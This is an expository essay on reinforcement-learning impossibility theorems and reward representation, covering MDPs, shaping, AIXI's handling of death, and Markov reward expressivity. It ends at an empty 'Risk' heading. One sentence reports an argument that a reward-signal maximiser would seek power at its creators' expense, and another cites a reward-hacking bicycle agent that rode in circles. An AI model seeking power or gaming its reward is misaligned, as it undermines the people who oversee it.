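# Impossibility results for reinforcement learning: their modelling assumptions and their choice of reward representation

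## What does it mean to prove that a reinforcement learning agent cannot learn something?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment it does not know. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and from these numbers it has to work out which ways of acting bring the most reward.

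An impossibility result for reinforcement learning is a theorem that no object of a given kind (a reward function, an agent, a rule for inferring rewards) meets a given standard in a given mathematical model. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey focused on AI safety, counts Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Turing's undecidability results as impossibility theorems and treats the no-go theorems of physics as closely related. People usually shorten an impossibility result for reinforcement learning to "reinforcement learning agents cannot learn X", which omits the model and makes very different claims sound alike.

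### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, the agent observes the environment's state at each time step and picks an action. The environment then produces a reward and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. This independence from the past is called the Markov property. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

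What the agent should make large is a total over time, so a poor reward now can be worth accepting. The usual total is the discounted return,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1 that shrinks each later reward a little more. Suppose a robot can take a reward of 4 at once and nothing afterwards, or collect 0, 0 and then 5. With γ = 0.9 the first course has a return of 4 and the second a return of 0.81 × 5 = 4.05, so waiting is better. With γ = 0.8 the second return drops to 0.64 × 5 = 3.2, and the robot should take the 4. The rewards are the same in both cases; only the discount factor has changed.

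Discounting can also make an endless sum of rewards finite. A reward of 1 at every step for ever has an infinite sum without discounting, but a discounted return of exactly 10 when γ = 0.9. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, instead end each episode after a fixed number of steps and add up the rewards without discounting.

Because chance affects an agent's return, theorists compare policies by their expected return, or value. A policy with the highest value is optimal. Regret is how far an agent's return falls short of the best achievable in the same environment.

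### The history-based model

An agent needs no memory to act optimally if it sees the whole state, which is a strong assumption outside games. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a supermarket shopper, who has to remember what is missing at home because nothing in the shop shows it. The thesis therefore uses a more general model. At each step the agent takes an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy gives the probability of each action after any history, and an environment gives the probability of each percept after any history and next action. Multiplying these probabilities step by step gives the probability of any history, and hence the expected return of any policy in any environment.

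An MDP is the special case in which the next percept depends only on the latest observation and action. Whether a problem is an MDP depends partly on how one models it. Leike notes that most of the Atari video games researchers use as tests become MDPs once the last four frames count as a single observation. Any problem becomes an MDP if the entire history counts as the state. But the history grows with every step, so the agent never visits the same state twice, and the usual algorithms for MDPs depend on repeated visits.

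A machine with one lamp and two buttons shows the difference between the models. The lamp glows red or green, each with probability one half, and then goes out. At the next step the agent presses the red or the green button, and earns a reward of 1 if the button matches the earlier colour. The lamp is dark when the agent chooses, so the agent can tell which button earns the reward from the history but not from the current observation.

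Leike also assumes throughout that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the discount weights have a finite sum. Together these assumptions guarantee that every environment has an optimal policy. Alexander, in *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, remarks that the field has no agreed formalisation and lists ways his own definition could vary. Agents and environments might or might not involve chance, or might have to be computable; the sets of actions and observations might be infinite; and rewards might come from a number system other than the real numbers. Most of these choices matter only when a theorem depends on them.

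### The parts of an impossibility result

These theorems differ in subject but share a five-part structure. A reader who cannot identify all five parts of a theorem does not yet know what it claims.

- The class of environments. It may contain all finite MDPs, all computable history-based environments, or just one hand-built example.
- The class of agents. This can be every function from histories to actions, or only agents without memory, or only agents that run a particular algorithm. In theorems about reward functions or about inferring rewards, those functions or inference rules take the agents' place.
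- The reward representation: what the reward may depend on, which values it may take, how it adds up over time and who observes it.
- The success standard. "Acts optimally from the first step", "acts optimally in the long run" and "keeps regret below some bound" are three different standards, and an agent can meet one and miss another.
- The order of "for all" and "there exists".

One example is Foster and Rakhlin's theorem about the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem in the field. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. The agent faces A slot machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and pulls one arm in each of T rounds. In the theorem, the environments are bandits whose average payouts lie between 0 and 1, with random noise of a fixed size added. The agents are all algorithms, including randomised ones. The reward is one real number, which the agent sees after each pull, and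 rewards add up over the rounds. The standard is regret of a smaller order than √(AT), for T at least as large as A. The theorem shows that for every algorithm, there is a bandit on which it fails to meet that standard.

With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, √(AT) is about 316, or roughly 0.03 per round, ignoring constant factors. An agent with regret of that order has learned a good deal, and UCB, a standard algorithm, roughly achieves it. So "cannot" in this theorem refers to a limit on how fast an agent can learn, not to bandits that can't be learned at all.

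### For every agent an environment, or one environment for every agent

The bandit theorem has the form "for every agent there is an environment in which it fails". In a casual summary, this sounds like "there is an environment in which every agent fails", which reverses the two halves.

An agent faces one of two copies of the lamp machine, without knowing which, and gets a single press. The first machine rewards a press that matches the lamp, and the second rewards a press that does not. An agent that matches with probability p succeeds with probability p on the first machine and 1 − p on the second. These cannot both exceed one half, so every agent fails at least half the time on at least one of the machines. Each machine is easy on its own, though, because always matching succeeds every time on the first and never matching succeeds every time on the second.

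The same thing happens with bandits. Foster and Rakhlin point out that a bandit whose first arm gives a reward of 1 and whose other arms give 0 is easy for an algorithm that happens to start with the first arm. In their proof, they fix the algorithm before choosing the bandit. They start from a reference bandit, work out how often the algorithm would pull each arm, pick an arm it would rarely pull, and make that arm slightly better than the rest. The algorithm then collects too little evidence from that arm to tell the new bandit from the reference bandit. For an algorithm that neglects a different arm, the proof would produce a different bandit.

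The claim that every agent in a class fails in the same environment is much stronger than the claim that each agent fails in some environment. The stronger claim implies the weaker one, but the lamp machines show that the converse is false. If only the weaker claim holds, a designer who knows the environment in advance can build an agent that does well in it, but if every agent in the class fails in the same environment, even a complete description of that environment does not help.

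The stronger form also cannot hold in every setting. Under Leike's assumptions, every environment has an optimal policy. If the class of agents contains all policies, and success means getting the best return achievable in the given environment, then no environment can defeat every agent, because its own optimal policy succeeds. A theorem of the stronger form must therefore set an absolute standard or restrict the class of agents. Excluding memory is enough. An agent whose press depends only on what it currently observes will match the colour of the lamp exactly half the time, whatever probabilities it uses, so this one environment defeats the whole class.

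### Four claims behind "cannot learn"

Sometimes "the agent cannot learn the task" means that no reward of the permitted type expresses the task. Suppose that on the lamp machine the reward may depend only on the current observation and the current press. Pressing the red button then earns the same amount whether the lamp was red or green earlier. The policy that always matches and the policy that always mismatches both press red half the time and green half the time, so their expected returns are equal, and no reward of this type ranks matching above mismatching. This claim is about reward functions and the rankings they produce, so it would hold even for an agent with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of the machine. A reward that may depend on the history can express the task.

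The difficulty may instead lie in finding out what the reward is. Suppose an observer watches a skilled operator three times, and each time the lamp glows red and the operator presses red. A reward for matching the lamp would explain this behaviour, but so would a reward for always pressing red. Both rewards are easy to write down, but the data do not determine which one the operator is pursuing. Watching the operator respond to a green lamp once would distinguish them. Other differences between rewards would not show up in any amount of such data, and theorists usually agree to ignore the harmless ones. For instance, multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policies. Anyone proving an impossibility result about identifiability has to specify which differences count.

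Even when the reward is correct and the agent receives it, there may be no agent that succeeds in every environment in the class. The two lamp machines with a single press and the bandit theorem are both examples. The obstacle is that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in and loses reward while finding out. This obstacle is smaller if the class is smaller or if early mistakes lose little reward. With a second press, an agent that remembers the outcome of the first knows which lamp machine it has.

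The narrowest claim is that one particular training procedure fails. Foster and Rakhlin describe the combination lock, an MDP made up of a chain of states with two actions in each. The good action leads one step along the chain, the bad action ends the attempt, and the only reward comes at the end. An agent that explores by choosing actions at random has to guess the whole sequence before it receives any reward. For a chain of 20 steps, the chance of doing so is about one in a million per attempt, and each further step halves it, so the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the length of the chain. Foster and Rakhlin also show that algorithms which explore deliberately, for example by assuming that states they have seldom tried may be valuable, keep regret within a polynomial in the length of the chain and the numbers of states and actions. The reward expresses the task, the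 agent receives it, and other agents succeed, so the failure is due to the procedure. A theorem or experiment that shows such a failure therefore supports no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general.

### From a theorem to a real system

An impossibility theorem is a conditional statement that if the environments, agents and rewards are as described, then no agent in the stated class meets the standard. Because this is true whatever the world is like, the theorem does not apply to a real agent until someone shows that the agent, its environment and its rewards fit the description.

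Physicists and philosophers of physics have long argued about this step. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines a no-go theorem as an argument that certain physically motivated assumptions, taken together, are incompatible with the predictions of a theory, so at least one of them must be given up. The proof does not show which one. In *Reconsidering No-Go Theorems from a Practical Perspective*, Cuffaro (2015) argues that Bell's inequalities, which constrain any locally causal description of joint measurement outcomes, are not in themselves no-go theorems, and that to turn them into such theorems "one must do more than just state them".

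Applying a reinforcement learning theorem to a real system requires bridging premises, which are informal claims connecting the theorem's model to that system. Each slot of the theorem needs at least one. For the environments, the premise is that the real setting resembles the class in the respects that the proof uses. Leike observes that an Atari game restarts after every loss, so no mistake is final, while a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing from it. A theorem that relies on recovery from mistakes therefore applies to the game but not to the robot. The order of quantifiers can add another premise, which is easy to overlook. If the theorem is that each agent fails in some environment, which may differ from agent to agent, its practical importance for a given agent depends on whether that agent will meet its bad environment or something like it. A doctor choosing among ten treatments,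 one of which plainly works, faces an easy bandit problem, so the worst case in the class has little bearing on her.

Some of a theorem's assumptions are left out of its statement because they belong to the framework in which it is proved, so *No-Go Theorems and the Foundations of Quantum Physics* (2019) recommends examining the framework as well as the listed assumptions. One such assumption in the models above is that the agent is separate from its environment, affecting it only through actions and being affected by it only through percepts. Leike considers this accurate for a chess program but often false for real-world agents, which are part of their environment and run on hardware inside it.

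The formal standard of success must also be connected to the practical goal. *Haag as a How-To Theorem* (Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch, 2023) discusses a case from outside machine learning. In the mid-1990s, the United States Forest Service had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest with stakeholders who disagreed. Arrow's theorem, a result on voting, shows that no procedure for combining individual rankings into a collective one satisfies a certain list of fairness conditions. The Forest Service continued with participatory planning anyway, and its plans became more sustainable as a result. The theorem was correct, but satisfying Arrow's conditions was a poor stand-in for the Forest Service's practical goal, which was a plan that stakeholders would accept as fair and leave unchallenged.

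Optimistic arguments need the same kind of premise. In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues conjectured that sufficiently good reinforcement learning agents could lead to artificial general intelligence, and they described the human world as an environment in which such an agent could learn. In his reply, Alexander compares this description with Newtonian physics. If the universe were literally Newtonian, one might conclude at once that it is computable, but because Newton's theory is an approximation, that conclusion needs a separate argument. Likewise, it is often useful to treat the human world as a reinforcement learning environment, but a theorem about all such environments does not automatically apply to the human world.

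Bridging premises also explain why a theorem can be sound despite an apparent counterexample. If a real agent matches the lamp on every trial, the theorem about memoryless agents still holds, and the first thing to check is whether the agent has somewhere to store the colour.

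## What is being chosen when a reward is written down?

The reward representation in a theorem combines four choices: what the reward depends on, which values it can take, how it adds up over time and where it comes from. Authors often settle most of them in a line of notation. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) defines a reward function as a map from S × A × S to the real numbers and fixes a discount rate between 0 and 1. In this model, a reward is a single real number that depends on a state, an action and the next state, and later rewards count for less. Each of these choices has alternatives, and which choices affect the result varies from theorem to theorem.

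### What the reward depends on

The reward may depend on the current state alone, on the state and the action, on the whole transition (state, action and next state), or on everything that has happened so far. Skalse and colleagues consider the choice among the first three usually a formality, because a modeller can add states that record the missing information. If a robot should lose reward for entering a room through the window, the model can have a separate state for being in the room after entering that way. Many authors prefer the narrower inputs because they make the model simpler.

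The choice of reward representation matters more when the environment can change. Suppose a delivery robot can take the road, for a certain reward of 3, or a shortcut, which leads to the depot with probability 0.8 (a reward of 10) and into a ditch with probability 0.2 (a reward of −20). The task ends either way. The shortcut's expected reward is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the robot should take it. Replacing the two transition rewards with a single reward of 4 for taking the shortcut does not change this, since only expected returns matter. But if rain raises the probability of the ditch to 0.4, the transition rewards average −2 and the robot should take the road, while the single reward is still 4 and still favours the shortcut.

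Anyone who has to infer the reward from data faces a worse version of this problem. Rewards of −92 for the depot and 388 for the ditch also average 4 in dry weather, but they average 100 in the rain. Skalse and colleagues prove that whenever two environments have different transition probabilities for some state and action, one can change the transition rewards so that their average stays the same in the first environment and takes any value in the second. This is possible because two different probability distributions over the next states give two independent linear equations for the rewards, which always have a solution. Data that determine only the averages in the first environment therefore place no constraint on the averages in the second for such states and actions. The result relies on rewards that depend on the next state, because a reward on states and actions alone cannot be redistributed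 among next states.

A history-based reward includes all the narrower kinds as special cases and can express more tasks, such as the one on the lamp machine. However, an agent can't return to a history to learn its reward.

### Which values the reward takes

Rewards are conventionally real numbers, and most theorists also keep them within a fixed interval, partly because unbounded rewards can leave an agent with nothing to maximise. Suppose a gamble pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possible payment adds 1 to the expected reward, so the sum is infinite. If every other payment is a loss instead, the sum never settles on a value. The problem is especially serious for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent that takes every computable environment into account. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) shows that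 if agents of this type have an unbounded utility function, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. The proof rests on assumptions that de Blanc calls plausible, with one possible exception.

Rational numbers suit theorems about computable agents because a program can store two fractions and check whether they are equal. No program can always decide whether two real numbers are equal when they are given as endless strings of digits.

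The reward can also be a vector. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues describe a setting in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* where each component measures performance on a different objective. The designer then needs a rule for comparing vectors. A weighted sum reduces the vector to a single number, but ranking the objectives in strict priority may not, which is one source of the doubt about whether real numbers are rich enough to represent rewards.

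The weakest option is a ranking of outcomes, which isn't enough to identify the best action when chance is involved. Suppose one action brings a reward of 3 for certain and another brings 5 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. Squaring the rewards leaves their ranking unchanged (0, then 9, then 25), but the gamble now averages 12.5, more than the certain 9. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that noiseless comparisons, which give only the order of the returns, don't contain enough information to find an optimal policy in an environment with chance.

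### How rewards add up

The discount factor determines whether the robot should take 4 at once or wait two steps for 5. If the robot maximises the undiscounted total instead, it should always wait. If it maximises the long-run average reward per step, both choices average 0 over an endless future, so it may choose either.

Discounting is popular mainly because finite returns make proofs tractable. The discounted sum can also be derived from axioms about preferences, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that these derivations typically need Markov assumptions that the history-based model drops.

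An undiscounted total of rewards suits tasks that end, and theorists usually add conditions to make sure that they do. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, requires a final state that the agent can't leave, that brings no further reward, and that every policy reaches with probability 1. Without discounting or conditions like these, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment that gives a single reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the first step at which the agent takes a certain action. The agent should take the action eventually, but at every step it would do better to wait one step longer.

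Average reward has the advantage of not using an arbitrary discount factor to favour the near future. But an agent that wastes its first million steps can have the same average as one that wastes none.

### Where the reward comes from

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes Hutter's AIXI model, in which the environment sends the agent a real-valued reward with each observation. This is the standard arrangement in reinforcement learning. It lets a theorist leave unspecified what the reward measures, because the agent only has to respond to a number.

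The agent can instead compute the reward from what it observes. Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward signal with a utility function, which assigns a value to each whole history. They do this partly because of an argument that an agent maximising an incoming signal would be driven to seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they sent. Their framework also covers Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, which receive no reward from outside and look for percepts that surprise them.

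The third possibility is a reward that depends on hidden facts. A designer may want a cleaning robot to clean the whole floor, including the parts behind furniture that its camera can't see. A reward based on the state of the whole floor is closest to the designer's goal, but the robot may be unable to find out how much reward it has earned. In an MDP with a known reward function, all three arrangements are equivalent because the agent sees the entire state and can work out the reward itself.

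### Changes that leave optimal behaviour alone

Two rewards that look different can make the same policies optimal, for instance when one is a positive multiple of the other.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number makes no difference to agents that act optimally, but it can change how other agents behave. The Boltzmann-rational agent, a common model of imperfect human choice, takes better actions more often but not always. If one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, such an agent might take it 73% of the time. Doubling all the rewards would raise this to 88%.

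Adding rewards is riskier. Designers often add them to guide an agent that would otherwise wait a long time for feedback, a practice known as reward shaping. Klassen quotes a 1998 report by Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who were training an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and the agent rode in circles around its starting point, collecting the bonus on each lap.

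Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a type of bonus in 1999 that can't have this effect. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to each state s, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, a bicycle that gains 3 by moving towards the goal loses 3 by moving back. With discounting, the bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … add up to

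(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The terms γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) and so on each occur once with a plus and once with a minus, so after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the starting state does not depend on the policy, and that γᵀΦ(s_T) tends to 0 in an endless task if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In a task that ends, the potential of the final state has to be 0. Every policy's return from s₀ then changes by exactly −Φ(s₀).

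Since all returns move by the same amount, the argument shows that the order of all policies is unchanged, not just which one is best, and that a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal. Skalse and colleagues show that even a Boltzmann-rational agent acts as before. Klassen suggests using an estimate of the best return achievable from each state as the potential. In a maze where moves succeed 80% of the time and each step gives a reward of −1, this estimate can be minus the distance to the exit, divided by 0.8.

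Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment's transitions and rewards, potential-based bonuses are the only bonuses on transitions that are certain to preserve the optimal policies, apart from rescaling. A designer who knows the environment can safely make many other changes, such as lowering the reward of an action that is already a mistake.

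Later researchers have extended the method. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a potential can also change over time without affecting the optimal policies. However, potentials that depend on actions need a correction after training, and one technique for turning an arbitrary bonus into a potential-based one altered the optimal policy in some cases.

### Adding a constant to every reward

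In an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9, adding 2 to every reward adds 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20 to every policy's return, so it doesn't change which policies are best. The addition is potential-based shaping with a potential of −20 in every state, because 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. The agent receives a positive bonus on every lap of a loop, but it would receive the same bonus anywhere else.

An agent in a maze might receive a reward of −1 per step, without discounting, until it reaches the exit. Leaving in 5 steps then has a return of −5, leaving in 12 steps has a return of −12, and wandering forever has a return of minus infinity. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1 and changes the returns to 5, 12 and infinity, so the shortest way out goes from being the best choice to the worst.

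Discounting doesn't prevent the reversal. With a discount factor of 0.9, the altered rewards give a return of about 4.1 for leaving in 5 steps and 10 for never leaving. The reversal occurs because the agent's behaviour determines how many times it receives the constant. If every episode lasted 100 steps, the constant would add 200 to every undiscounted return and leave their ranking unchanged.

Setting the final state's potential to 0, as the rule requires, repairs the discounted maze. With a potential of −20 everywhere else, each ordinary step still earns a bonus of 2, but the step through the exit earns 20. Staying for ever would earn the same discounted total, so the agent no longer loses any bonus by leaving.

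The claim that adding a constant to every reward is harmless therefore applies to endless tasks and tasks of fixed length. A proof that begins by moving all rewards into the interval from 0 to 1 relies on this claim, so the proof may not hold for tasks that the agent can end.

### AIXI and death

AIXI's formal definition implicitly allows its interaction with the environment to end, although that interaction is supposed to go on for ever. AIXI predicts its percepts with a weighted mixture of environments, each corresponding to a program, and shorter programs get more weight. Some programs eventually stop producing output, and because of the halting problem no algorithm can exclude them all. As a result, the probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next percepts can add up to less than 1.

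Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. With that probability, no percept arrives and the agent takes no further action. They prove that, for an agent maximising expected return, this is equivalent to entering a state where the reward is always 0. The value is 0 because the sum of rewards stops when the agent dies, not because anyone explicitly chose it.

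Their main results concern AIμ, a relative of AIXI that knows its true environment from the start. If rewards are never negative, AIμ avoids any action certain to kill it, as long as some other action has a positive value. If all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Suppose it can earn 0.6 at every step with a discount factor of 0.9. Living is then worth 6 and dying 0. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves the range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0], which makes living worth −4 and leaves dying at 0. If the designer had modelled death as an explicit state and subtracted 1 there as well, dying would be worth −10, and the agent would go on living.

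Unlike AIμ, AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it has to estimate its risk of death, and surviving biases that estimate downwards. Suppose it gives equal weight to a world with a 10% chance of death at each step and to an otherwise identical world with none. Each step it survives is evidence for the safe world, and after 50 steps the odds are nearly 200 to 1. If the risky world is the true one, the agent can't correct its estimate, because the evidence it needs would be its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on its actual path tends to 0 whatever the real risk is. AIXI may still believe that an action it has never tried, such as jumping off a cliff, would be fatal. So the theorems about AIμ don't transfer to AIXI without an account of what AIXI believes about each action.

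Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward range as a safety device, since an agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it could. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

Wyeth and Hutter question the interpretation all this depends on. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to coincide with a chance of death, and they suggest treating it as ignorance instead. When a program stops making predictions, the interaction may well continue, but that program provides no information about how. The agent then evaluates each policy by its worst case over all ways of distributing the missing probability among possible continuations. This worst-case value is a Choquet integral.

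If rewards are non-negative and can be 0, the worst continuation is an endless series of zeros, and the two interpretations give every policy the same value. With other rewards, the two values can differ. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action gives reward 1 and a risky action gives reward 2, but each time the agent chooses the risky action, the percepts stop with probability 1/2. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table compares always choosing the safe action with always choosing the risky one, for these rewards and for two shifted versions of them.

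| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of playing safe | Value of taking the risk if missing probability means death | Value of taking the risk if it means ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

On the death interpretation, subtracting 1 from both rewards makes the risk worth taking, whereas on the ignorance interpretation, taking the risk is better by 1/3 in every row. Wyeth and Hutter don't draw the general conclusion, but it follows from their definition that a constant shift can't change which policy is best on the ignorance interpretation, because it moves the worst continuation along with everything else.

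The ignorance interpretation also depends on an arbitrary choice, the lowest reward the model permits. In the first row the agent takes the risk because the worst case its model permits is a reward of 1 at every step. If the model also permitted a reward of 0, the value of taking the risk would fall to 2/3 and the agent would play safe, even if the environment never gave a reward of 0.

Computability is another reason to favour the revision. With non-negative utilities that meet suitable conditions, a program can approximate the worst-case value from below ever more closely. The same is not always true of the value under the death interpretation once rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter nonetheless call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst. They leave open the alternative, following Ray Solomonoff, of rescaling the probabilities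 so that they add up to 1 again. The interaction would then never end, so adding a constant to every reward would be as harmless as in any other endless task.

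## Which tasks can no reward on the current state and action express?

On the lamp machine, no Markov reward ranks matching above mismatching, because the agent's current observation leaves out the colour of the lamp. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) showed that letting the agent see the whole state does not always solve this problem. The state of a finite MDP contains everything that helps predict what happens next, but it may leave out something the designer cares about.

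### Three meanings of "task"

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learner, Bob, only through a reward function. Whether a reward function can express the task depends on what counts as a task, and they consider three definitions.

- A set of acceptable policies. Alice divides the deterministic policies, which fix one action for each state, into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward expresses the task if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. Under a looser criterion, the acceptable policies may have different returns as long as each of them beats every unacceptable policy.
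- An ordering of policies. Alice ranks some or all of the deterministic policies, and their expected returns must agree with every comparison she makes.
- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of states and actions of some fixed length, and their discounted returns must agree. She might want Bob to reach a goal within thirty steps or, failing that, a nearer one within twenty.

Naming only the best policy would be simpler, but it leaves out how the other policies compare. In a grid with a goal and a fire, Bob would not learn from it that standing still is better than walking into the fire.

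The main theorem is that for each kind of task, some environment has a task of that kind that no Markov reward can express. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026), which treats reward as a notation for preferences over behaviour, restates the theorem for sets of acceptable policies but overstates it by claiming that every finite environment has an inexpressible set. An environment with one state and two actions has only three possible sets of acceptable policies (the first action, the second, or both), and rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) express them.

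### A proof with two rooms and two buttons

Suppose an agent alternates between two rooms regardless of its actions, and each room has buttons A and B. Its task is to press different buttons in the two rooms. Of the four deterministic policies, AB (A in the first room, B in the second) and BA are acceptable, and AA and BB are not.

Suppose some Markov reward makes both AB and BA optimal. An optimal policy takes a best action in every state it visits, since otherwise switching to a better action would improve it. Since AB and BA are both optimal, A and B must both be best actions in the first room, and likewise in the second. Every combination of the two buttons is therefore optimal, including AA and BB.

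The looser criterion doesn't help. If r₁ and r₂ are the rewards in the two rooms and the agent starts in the first, the policy that presses X and then Y has the return

V(XY) = (r₁(X) + γr₂(Y)) / (1 − γ²)

Adding up the returns of the acceptable policies and those of the unacceptable ones gives the same four rewards with the same weights, so

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB)

For example, if AB and BA have returns of 10 and 8, the other two returns add up to 18, so at least one is 9 or more, which is more than BA's return. The equation also holds for two-step trajectories, without the division by 1 − γ², so the same example proves the theorem for all three kinds of task.

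Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transitions doesn't make this task expressible. A Markov reward can't make an action's merit in one room depend on what the agent does in the other. It can't express "always move in the same direction" on a grid for the same reason, since a policy that goes north in some places and east in others mixes two acceptable policies.

The four policies in the two rooms form 15 non-empty sets. For 9 of these, a Markov reward can make exactly the policies in the set optimal. The looser criterion raises this to 13 by adding the four sets that exclude a single policy. For example, a reward of 1 for each press of A is enough to express "anything except BB". No Markov reward can express the other two sets, the diagonal pairs AB with BA and AA with BB, under either criterion.

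### Deciding whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also give algorithms that find a suitable Markov reward or establish that there is none. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. In the two rooms with γ = 0.9, AB's discounted counts are 5.26 for pressing A in the first room and 4.74 for pressing B in the second. These counts don't depend on the rewards, so "AB beats AA" is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithms use linear programming, a standard method for solving such inequalities, to look for rewards that satisfy all of them with the largest possible margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

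There can be an enormous number of unacceptable policies, but the algorithm only needs inequalities for those that differ from an acceptable policy in a single state. Any policy that isn't optimal can be made optimal by a series of improvements, each in one state. If an unacceptable policy were better than an acceptable one, its series of improvements would pass through one of these neighbours just before reaching the acceptable set. That neighbour would also be better than the acceptable policy, which the inequalities rule out.

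The computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the environment and the task description if rewards can be any real numbers. If rewards can take only finitely many values, the problem becomes NP-hard for orderings of policies, meaning no efficient algorithm is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

The algorithm can also look for one reward that works in several environments by combining their inequalities. However, a task can be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward expressing it in both. Abel and colleagues prove this with an example in which the agent should take the first action in state 1 and the second action in state 2. The first action means "stay" in one environment and "move" in the other, so a reward on states would have to be higher for state 1 in one environment and for state 2 in the other. Their proof allows only rewards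 on states. A reward that also depends on the action solves this example by giving 1 for each prescribed action, but Abel and colleagues suspect that similar examples exist for such rewards.

The paper measures how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of a small environment and running the algorithm on each set. The default environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and random transitions, and the default set had two policies. In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, and clearly more sets were expressible under the looser criterion than under the strict one. The share of expressible sets fell as the sets grew, and it fell most strikingly as the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

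The two-room argument explains this last trend. Two policies that differ in one state can't be mixed to make a new policy, but two that differ in three states can be mixed to make six. If the policies visit every state, any reward that makes the original two optimal makes those six optimal too. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may be specific to their environments. A random set of policies is also a poor stand-in for a task somebody wants done, so the results don't show how often designers run into the problem.

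In a second experiment, an agent learned to cross a 4 × 3 grid with the standard Q-learning algorithm, slipping sideways 35% of the time. One version used the ordinary reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, and the other used a reward that the linear program had designed for two very cautious policies. Over 50 runs of 250 episodes, the agent quickly learned one of the cautious policies with the designed reward, but settled on slightly different behaviour with the ordinary one. This confirms that the construction works, but it is weak evidence that designed rewards speed up learning, because the designers had to know the desired policies in advance.

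### Several objectives

If a task is a single deterministic policy, a Markov reward can always express it by giving 0 for the prescribed action in each state and −1 for any other. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point this out but adopt a stricter standard, in which a task is an ordering of all policies, including randomised ones, and a reward must reproduce the whole ordering. They do this because training in a complex environment rarely finds an optimal policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

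They first consider tasks with several rewards, where a rule ranks policies by their expected returns on each. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if some weighted sum of the returns gives the same ranking. The proof, like the linear program, relies on each return being a linear function of how often the policy takes each action in each state. A linear function that depends only on other linear functions must be a weighted sum of them, up to a constant.

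Suppose an agent serves two users and acts once. One action gives the first user 10 and the second user 0, and the other action does the reverse. The designer wants to maximise the expected return of whichever user does worse. Either action scores 0, but a coin flip between them gives each user 5 on average and scores 5. A single reward of x for the first action and y for the second gives the coin flip an expected return of (x + y)/2, which can't exceed both x and y. Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward can express this objective unless one of the original rewards has the lowest return under every policy. Maximising one return subject to a minimum for another is also inexpressible, unless the two rewards rank policies alike or the minimum makes no difference to the ranking. Strict priority between objectives generally can't be expressed either.

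### Risk

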